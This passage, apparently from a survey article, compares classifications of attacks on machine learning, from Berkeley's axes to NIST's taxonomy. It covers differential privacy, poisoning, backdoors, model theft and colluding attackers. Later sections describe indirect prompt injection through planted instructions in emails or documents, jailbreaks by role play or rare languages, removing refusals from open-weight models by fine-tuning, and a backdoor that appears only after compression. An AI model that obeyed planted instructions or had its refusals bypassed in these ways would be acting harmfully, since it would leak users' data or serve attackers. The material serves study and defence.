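where δ is a very small number, often described as the probability that the guarantee fails. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved that the total ε then grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, when each ε is small. For 50 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, their bound gives a total of 3.9 instead of 5.

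Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If a study finds that a job doubles the risk of a disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about anyone with that job, including people who weren't in the study. NIST reports that differential privacy also failed to stop property inference, in which the attacker estimates, for example, what share of the training records have some sensitive attribute. It doesn't prevent theft of the model either.

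### Private support vector machines

A published classifier reveals many numbers at once. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, worked out how much noise a support vector machine (SVM) needs. A linear SVM scores an item by a weighted sum of its features, and chooses the weights w to minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ)

The first term penalises large weights, and C sets how much the training errors count against this penalty. Each example contributes only a share C/n of the second term, so replacing one example can't change the weights much. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the sum of the absolute changes in the weights is at most

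4LCκ√F / n

where F is the number of features, κ is the greatest length of an item's feature vector, and L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the score. Their private SVM trains normally, adds Laplace noise of scale 4LCκ√F/(εn) to each weight, and publishes the result.

With 100,000 examples, 100 features, ε = 0.5, and L, C and κ all equal to 1, the noise on each weight has a scale of 0.0008. The utility theorem then guarantees, with 95% probability, that no item's score changes by more than 0.12. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so only items fairly close to the boundary could get a different label. The bound is loose because it covers all possible items at once. For a single item, the standard deviation of the change is at most about 0.001. With only 1,000 examples, the noise is 100 times larger and the bound is too large to be useful, although the standard deviation for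 a single item is still at most 0.11.

SVMs that draw curved boundaries usually store their rule as a weighted sum over some of the training examples, so publishing the rule also reveals those examples. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid this by generating random features that approximate the curved rule, training a linear SVM on them and adding noise to its weights. The random features don't depend on the training data, so publishing them reveals nothing about it.

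They also prove that a private classifier can't imitate the SVM too closely. Suppose it must stay within a of the SVM's scores with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of missing this target. If a is less than √C/(2n), then

ε ≥ ln [ (1 − δ) / δ ]

For δ = 5%, ε must be at least 2.9. The proof uses two training sets that differ in one label but produce SVMs whose scores are about 2a apart. A classifier that is accurate for both sets must be near the first SVM at least 95% of the time when trained on the first set, and at most 5% of the time when trained on the second. The ratio of these probabilities is at least 19, and ln 19 is about 2.9.

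For a common type of curved SVM, the limit is stricter if the boundary can bend sharply around single examples, which the width parameter σ controls. At σ = 0.1, the same argument with 33 training sets gives ε ≥ 6.4, and the limit grows as σ shrinks. But these results rule out only extremely close imitations. With 100,000 examples and C = 1, the linear result applies to tolerances below 0.000005. Rubinstein and colleagues left limits for larger tolerances as an open problem.

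### Noise in the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues instead add the noise before training, as a random term b·w in the function that the learner minimises. This term pushes the weights slightly in a random direction.

A case with one weight shows why perturbing the objective can work better than perturbing the result. Suppose that without noise the learner would minimise ½h(w − m)², so the best weight is m, and h measures how firmly the data and the penalty determine it. Adding a noise term bw to the objective moves the minimum to m − b/h. The same b therefore shifts the weight less when h is large, whereas noise added to the finished weight shifts it by the same amount whatever h is. In tests on real data, perturbing the objective generally gave more accurate classifiers.

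The method needs stronger assumptions. The loss must be convex and differentiable, which excludes the standard SVM loss, so Chaudhuri and colleagues use a smooth approximation of it. The original guarantee also holds only if the learner finds the exact minimum. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) calls this requirement impractical for large problems and uses a later version of the method that allows approximate solutions.

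Choosing settings such as C can leak data too, because designers usually compare several values on held-out records. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore also give a private method for this step. It trains a classifier for each setting on a separate part of the data, then picks one at random, favouring the more accurate ones.

### Noise in the gradients

Neural networks don't have convex objectives, so neither proof applies to them. Their designers mostly use a method called DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues described in 2016. At each training step, the learner

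1. calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch,
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit c to length c,
3. adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise proportional to c, and divides by the size of the batch, and
4. updates the model with the result.

Step 2 limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The privacy losses of all the training steps add up to a total ε and δ.

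In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) call it the largest open-weight model trained this way, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one training sequence of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from δ.

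Private training on this scale needs very large batches. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of 0.614c for each parameter. Over a billion parameters, this gives a random vector about 19,000c long, while the gradient of one example is at most c long. Dividing by a batch of about 518,000 sequences reduces the noise to about 0.04c. With a batch of 1,000 and the same noise, it would be about 19c, while the average gradient would still be at most c long.

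The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

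Many developers apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the text from the original training. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports worse text from five models fine-tuned this way with ε set to 10, 5 or 1.

### What one record means

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorised some text. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

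The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because it treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. The training mixture could include some documents up to seven times. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the permitted factor is e^(7×2) = e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A fact about a person that appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

### Poisoning that increases leakage

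Causative privacy attacks were largely theoretical in 2011. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of the training data can make membership inference on chosen records 10 to 100 times more effective. The attacker adds copies of the target record with a wrong label. The model learns that label confidently if the real record is absent, but is less confident if the record is present, because its correct label conflicts with the copies. The attacker can detect this difference. They also found that an attacker who controls half the data can make everyone else's records more exposed without choosing a target.

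NIST describes similar results for property inference, where an attacker who adds poisoned records with the attribute of interest can more easily estimate how common that attribute is.

A differentially private learner limits what poisoning can reveal about any one record, because its guarantee holds whatever the other records are. It does not similarly limit property inference, which concerns many records at once.

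### Auditing a claimed ε

A designer can make a mistake in the proof or the program, so researchers also measure leakage directly. The auditor plants unusual records, called canaries, in some training runs and then tries to tell which models trained on them. If δ is negligible, the definition requires that

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

Suppose a test detects a canary in 60% of the models that trained on it, and wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. Then ε must be at least ln 60, or about 4.1. If the designer claimed ε = 2 and the auditor ran enough trials to rule out chance, the claim is false. In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to show that a published implementation of private training did not meet its stated guarantee. With newer methods, an auditor can plant many canaries in a single model instead of training hundreds of models.

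An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm one, since a better attack might reveal more. Mathematical analysis gives an upper limit on ε, but that limit may be much higher than the true value. NIST says that operators therefore often accept large values to keep their results useful. For the 2020 US census, ε was 19.61, which allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 330 million. This formal guarantee is very weak, though the real leakage is probably far smaller.

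### Does differential privacy limit poisoning?

The definition limits the effect of a changed record whatever the reason for the change, so it also applies to poisoning. Suppose an attacker replaces k records. Let D₀ be the clean data, D₁ the data after one replacement, and so on up to D(k). Each database is a neighbour of the one before, so for any bad outcome B, such as a filter that blocks a certain invoice,

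P(B | D(k)) ≤ e^ε × P(B | D(k−1)) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × P(B | D₀)

The attack can therefore make the outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely. In 2019, Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu used this argument to show that private learners resist attackers who can change only a few records. The table shows how quickly the protection disappears.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
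| 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 485 million |
| 100 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 10⁸⁷ |
| 250 | 12 | 72 billion | 10²¹⁷ |

If the outcome has probability p without poisoning, the bound is useless once e^(kε)p reaches 1, or when

k ≥ ln(1/p) / ε

For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, this takes 70 records at ε = 0.1 but only four at ε = 2. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. If each counted as one record, keeping the factor to about 2.7 would require an ε of 0.004, 500 times smaller than VaultGemma's. The noise needed for such a small ε would also make the learner less accurate, so p itself might rise.

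An attack can fail even when the privacy bound is too weak to rule it out. In the example of the average, 100 poisoned records at ε = 0.5 give a factor of e⁵⁰, which rules out nothing. Yet each record is between 0 and 1, so 100 of them can move the true mean of 1,000 values by at most 0.1. The cap on each value provides this protection, with or without noise. DP-SGD's limit on each gradient may help in a similar way, although small changes can add up over many steps. In federated learning, where many devices send updates to a shared model, NIST finds that such limits and differential privacy can reduce poisoning to some extent but usually make the model less accurate.

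The guarantee also depends on how many records the attacker changes, so it suits the insertion model but not the alteration model. An attacker who sends chaff through a network can alter all 2,016 time slices in a week. Even at ε = 0.01 per slice, the factor would be over 500 million, however little traffic the attacker added to each one.

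## Attacks that the three axes do not place

Huang and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker can corrupt the training data and the items the trained classifier has to label, and the players then count the wrong labels. Many later attacks don't fit this description because the attacker changes something else or the harm isn't a wrong label.

### Backdoors

In 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed those images' labels to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in attacks on face recognition. Others kept the correct labels on the poisoned images, which usually requires poisoning more images.

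A backdoor attacker typically needs control over both the training data and later inputs. The red herring attack of 2006 also requires both, because a worm's early copies carry decoys and its later copies have to leave them out. NIST overlooks this attack when it calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require both. The Berkeley game lets a causative attacker choose the procedures for producing both the training data and the later inputs, so a backdoor is a causative attack, usually on integrity.

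Specificity is harder to determine for a backdoor attack. During training, the attacker only has to choose a mark, not the items that will carry it, and can later add the mark to any item. The attack can therefore affect as many items as an indiscriminate one while leaving items without the mark unaffected.

The attacker doesn't always have to supply a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a company's name, customers will type it themselves. NIST lists a language model that gives bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain phrase as an example of targeted poisoning, but it could equally count as a backdoor.

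Backdoors are also hard to find. Some defences search for a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer, but they generally assume the trigger always looks the same. Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

### Model theft

A company may sell access to a model while keeping the model itself secret. An attacker can send it many inputs, record the answers and train a substitute on them. Oliynyk and colleagues describe three measures of success:

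- Accuracy is the share of test items that the substitute labels correctly.
- Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original.
- Transferability measures how often adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the original.

Suppose the original and the substitute each label 90 of 100 test images correctly but make mistakes on different images. The substitute's accuracy is 90%, but its fidelity is only 80%. This substitute may be good enough for a competitor who wants to sell a similar service, while someone planning an evasion attack cares more about transferability.

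Model theft is exploratory, since the attacker only sends queries. It doesn't fit privacy, the obvious category of violation, because Huang and colleagues defined that as harm to the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Model theft harms the owner and may not harm the users. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner can't legally protect a model once it leaks. NIST deals with the problem by using "privacy" for leaks about both the model and its training data.

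Specificity hardly applies to model theft, because the thief isn't interested in particular items. They may want a complete substitute for the model or just a few facts about it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for example, recovered one layer of some commercial language models and the size of their internal representations. Making a copy that behaves identically is computationally intractable in general, so most thieves settle for an approximation.

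### Inputs that waste computing time

Sponge attacks, which NIST calls energy-latency attacks, use inputs that take unusually long to process. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests that each take a hundredth of a second, for a total of ten seconds. An attacker who adds ten requests that each take one second doubles the total processing time, even if the system answers every request correctly.

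This is an exploratory availability attack under the 2010 definition but not the 2011 ones. The game's scoring doesn't cover it either, because that scoring compares labels. The cost function C could include a term for computing time, but it would also have to count delays to other people's requests. NIST lists these attacks under availability and notes that the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

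### Tampering with the model

In federated learning, a server averages the updates that devices send to the shared model. A malicious device doesn't have to corrupt any data, because it can simply send a false update. If n devices take part and the attacker wants the average to be v, they send

n × v − (the sum of the other updates)

If 99 honest updates are each 0.1 and the attacker wants the average of all 100 to be −1, the attacker sends −109.9. The server could reject such an extreme value, but attackers can design less conspicuous updates that pass its checks. NIST reports that most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised devices no longer take part regularly.

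The classification can cover this attack if each update counts as a data point. The insertion model then applies, since the attacker controls a few updates and can set them to any value.

A tampered model file is a bigger problem for the classification. Many developers download a model that someone else trained, so they receive f without applying a learning algorithm to data. An attacker can also change the algorithm itself. One attack manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model does badly on certain classes, even though all the data is clean. In another, a language model behaves well until the user compresses it to run on a smaller device, so testing the original would not reveal the harmful behavior.

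These attacks resemble causative attacks because they change what the system has learned. But Huang and colleagues defined causative attacks by their influence over training data, and a defender who checks only that data will miss the attacks described here.

### False deletion requests

Privacy laws let people ask for the removal of their data, and removing its influence from a trained model is called unlearning. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) studies an attacker who uses such requests to make a model worse. The paper describes the attacker by the number and share of items they can have removed, what they know about the model, and whether they know the training data or can add to it.

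The attack is causative, and it violates availability if it makes the model bad enough. But it fits neither corruption model well, since the attacker neither adds points nor makes small changes to existing ones. Deletion can also activate poison that was harmless before. Suppose a webmail provider's shared filter uses the SpamBayes formula and has trained on equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. An attacker with several accounts reports ten messages containing a new supplier's name as spam and ten as legitimate. The name scores 0.5, so the filter ignores it, and a test at this point would find nothing wrong. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the ten messages reported as legitimate, and the score rises to 0.95.

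In experiments on three image collections, Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% of the training data at random. Models retrained from scratch lost very little accuracy. To reduce computation, another method splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. With this method, accuracy fell steadily as more data was removed. Random removal probably understates the danger, because a clever attacker would choose which data to delete.

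Their proposed defence, "healing", replaces each deleted item with a similar one from a reserve. They acknowledge the paradox that a more similar replacement restores more of what the person wanted removed.

### Prompt injection

An assistant built on a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward private messages, the model may follow it. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. The attack is direct if the attacker uses the system themselves, and indirect if they plant the text in an email, web page or document that the system will read. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user.

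Prompt injection is exploratory by definition because it does not alter training. But an assistant's answer usually has no true label y, so "false negative" has no clear meaning. NIST therefore defines an integrity violation more broadly, as forcing a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. An attacker might violate integrity by planting text that makes the assistant misreport a source. The attacker could also use planted text to violate availability by instructing the assistant not to use its search tool, or privacy by making it send data to the attacker's website.

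The line between training and use has also become less clear. Many assistants look up documents in a stored collection before they answer. Researchers have shown that a single malicious document there can control the answers to certain questions. Nobody retrains the model, so the attack is exploratory, but it keeps affecting users, as poisoned training data does, until someone removes the document. As with poisoning, the best defence may be to check what goes into the collection.

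### Misuse

In all these attacks, someone makes the system fail its owner or its users, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker and the system does what the user asks. Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with harmful acts, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. NIST describes two common approaches. One sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example through role play. The other puts the request in a form that the model can process but its safety training didn't cover, such as a less common language.

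A jailbreak can count as an exploratory integrity attack if the refusal mechanism is treated as a classifier of requests. A harmful request that gets an answer is then a false negative, like spam that gets past a filter. But in a jailbreak, the person who receives the harmful output is the one who wanted it, and the victims may have no connection with the system.

The analogy of a game between an attacker and a defender fails when developers publish a model's parameters. A user can then train the model further on their own computer until it stops refusing requests. The user chooses the training data, runs the learning algorithm and operates the system, so there is no separate defender.

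### NIST's classification

NIST published a first version of its own classification in January 2024 and announced a revised version, with a new index of attacks, in March 2025. The classification covers predictive systems, such as spam filters, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group, it describes an attack by its stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

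For predictive systems, NIST lists six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training items.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters, for example by sending false updates in federated learning.
- Testing data control: altering the items that the finished model has to label.
- Label limit: whether the attacker can choose the labels of poisoned items. This is really a restriction on the attacker.
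- Source code control: changing the learning algorithm or the software it relies on.
- Query access: sending inputs and seeing the answers.

For generative systems, NIST keeps training data control, model control and query access. It adds resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages the system will read. It also adds misuse to the three violations.

NIST published a draft of a newer edition on 9 November 2026, under the same title. The draft describes attacks by much the same features. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools, and has a separate index of attacks on them. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 version is still the latest final one.

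The table shows what became of the concepts from 2011.

| Huang and colleagues | NIST, March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: causative or exploratory | Stage of attack, plus capabilities | Split in two |
| Violation: integrity, availability or privacy | The same three, plus misuse for generative systems | Kept, with broader definitions |
| Specificity: targeted to indiscriminate | No separate axis, but "targeted poisoning" is a named attack | Dropped as a scale |
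| Corruption: insertion or alteration | Training data control | Merged, without a measure of effort |
| Knowledge of algorithm, features and data | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Reduced to three grades |

Splitting the influence axis improves the classification. An attacker who sends a false update and one who poisons a dataset both act during training, but they need different access, and different defences stop them.

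Without a separate axis for specificity, NIST's scheme has no natural place for the focused attack on SpamBayes, a targeted availability attack. NIST associates poisoning that violates availability with damage to all items, and poisoning that violates integrity with damage to a few. Its scheme would therefore class the focused attack as targeted poisoning and an integrity violation, even though no harmful message gets through. NIST also describes attacks on whole subpopulations, which fall between the two extremes and would be easy to place on a scale of specificity.

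The three grades of knowledge can also mislead. NIST describes Nelson and colleagues' attacks on spam filters as white-box, with an attacker who knows the training data. But for one of these, the dictionary attack, the attacker needs only a list of common words.

### Attackers who work together

Both classifications describe one attacker at a time. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, consider attackers who share what they have learned or who prepare the way for each other. They describe each attacker by seven sets:

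TM = (objectives, roles, capabilities, optimisation, model knowledge, interaction, data knowledge)

The description uses sets because one attacker may, for example, have several roles. The next table applies it to two attackers based on one of the paper's experiments.

| Set | What it records | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the attack should achieve | Reconstruct training records | Find out what share of the training records belongs to some group |
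| Roles | The attacker's place in the system, such as data provider, model trainer or client | Client in federated learning | Client |
| Capabilities | Whether they follow the prescribed procedure | Follows it, but records everything | Follows it |
| Optimisation | Whether they adapt queries to earlier answers | No | No |
| Model knowledge | From none to white-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Interaction | Number of queries allowed | Unlimited | Limited |
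| Data knowledge | Overlap between their own data and the training data | None at first | None at first |

The second attacker wants to know, for instance, whether 50% or 90% of the people in the training photographs belong to one sex. As in LiRA, they compare the real model with "shadow" models, here trained on data with each composition. This works best if their data is similar to the real training data, which they don't have. The combined attack goes as follows:

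1. The first attacker uses the model's gradients to reconstruct some of the training photographs.
2. They pass these photographs to the second attacker, whose data knowledge changes from no overlap to partial overlap.
3. The second attacker trains better shadow models and queries the real model as before.

On a collection of celebrity photographs, the second attacker was right 63% of the time without help. This rose to 81% when reconstructed photographs replaced a quarter of their data, and to 88% when they replaced three quarters.

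In general, the first attack can help the second if it produces something that the second attack needs and the second attacker doesn't already have. If the second attacker already had the whole training set, for example, the reconstructed photographs would be useless.

Merging the two descriptions would exaggerate the threat, because the merged attacker would have white-box knowledge and unlimited queries, while the second attacker receives only some imperfect photographs. These imperfections can matter. In a similar test on membership inference, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions replaced half of the data, but fell to 2.1% when they replaced three quarters.

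Duddu and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting which attacks help each other. Under this rule, one attack can help another if it improves a factor the other depends on, such as the similarity of the attacker's data to the training data. The rule agrees with the 40 papers they collected, and they tested five new combinations. But it predicts that one attack can help the other in 36 of the 37 pairs they consider, so finding a few pairs that work is weak evidence for it.

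The only negative prediction is that poisoning a model makes it harder to steal. The test of this is hard to interpret because the poison also damaged the original model, whose accuracy on a set of 100 image classes fell from 62% to 34% with 5% poison. A copy made with 25,000 queries was about as accurate, at 35%, so its low accuracy may only reflect that of the original. Poisoning did make the copy less faithful, as it agreed with the original on only 40% of the test images, compared with 67% without poison.

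Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule relies on correlations and has no theoretical guarantee. Even so, their experiments show that a defender who assesses each attacker separately can underestimate the danger.

### A few axes or a list of attacks

The Berkeley classification has twelve classes, so a designer can go through them in an afternoon and ask what each would mean for their system. The seven sets give more than 55,000 combinations, even if an attacker has only one value in each set. Many of these combinations make no sense, but there are too many for anyone to consider them all.

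A small set of axes also shows which classes of attack are empty, which a list of known attacks can't do. In the early papers, for example, the class of indiscriminate causative attacks on privacy was empty.

Not all of the axes are exhaustive. The first covers every attack if "training" includes all the ways of producing a model, since an attack either influences training or doesn't. The violation axis lists only the harms the group thought of, which is why NIST could add a fourth.

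A catalogue is more useful for everyday work. The term "backdoor poisoning" helps an engineer choose specific tests and defences, whereas "causative integrity attack" gives little indication of what to fix. NIST numbers each entry in its index, which Vassilev, the 2025 edition's first author, expected to help companies build products that check compliance and universities plan courses. NIST can also add entries as new attacks appear. This would suit the continual monitoring and updating of AI systems that NIST (2026) favoured in June, when it announced a mathematical proof supporting that approach.

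NIST's index is supposed to number attacks by the type of violation they cause, but one attack can cause several. Direct prompt injection, for example, has a number from the availability series but appears under all four violations. "Supply chain attacks" is a heading alongside the violations, although it describes a route rather than a harm. The text of the 2025 edition gives a number to prompts that make a model waste time, but the index omits that number. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on a page of the index and planned to correct it in a later version.

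It is better to classify attacks with a few questions first, and then use the catalogue for examples and references. False deletion requests, for example, are missing from NIST's 2025 index, so a designer who searches it might never think of them. But a designer who asks how an outsider could change the training data will soon consider adding, altering and removing items.
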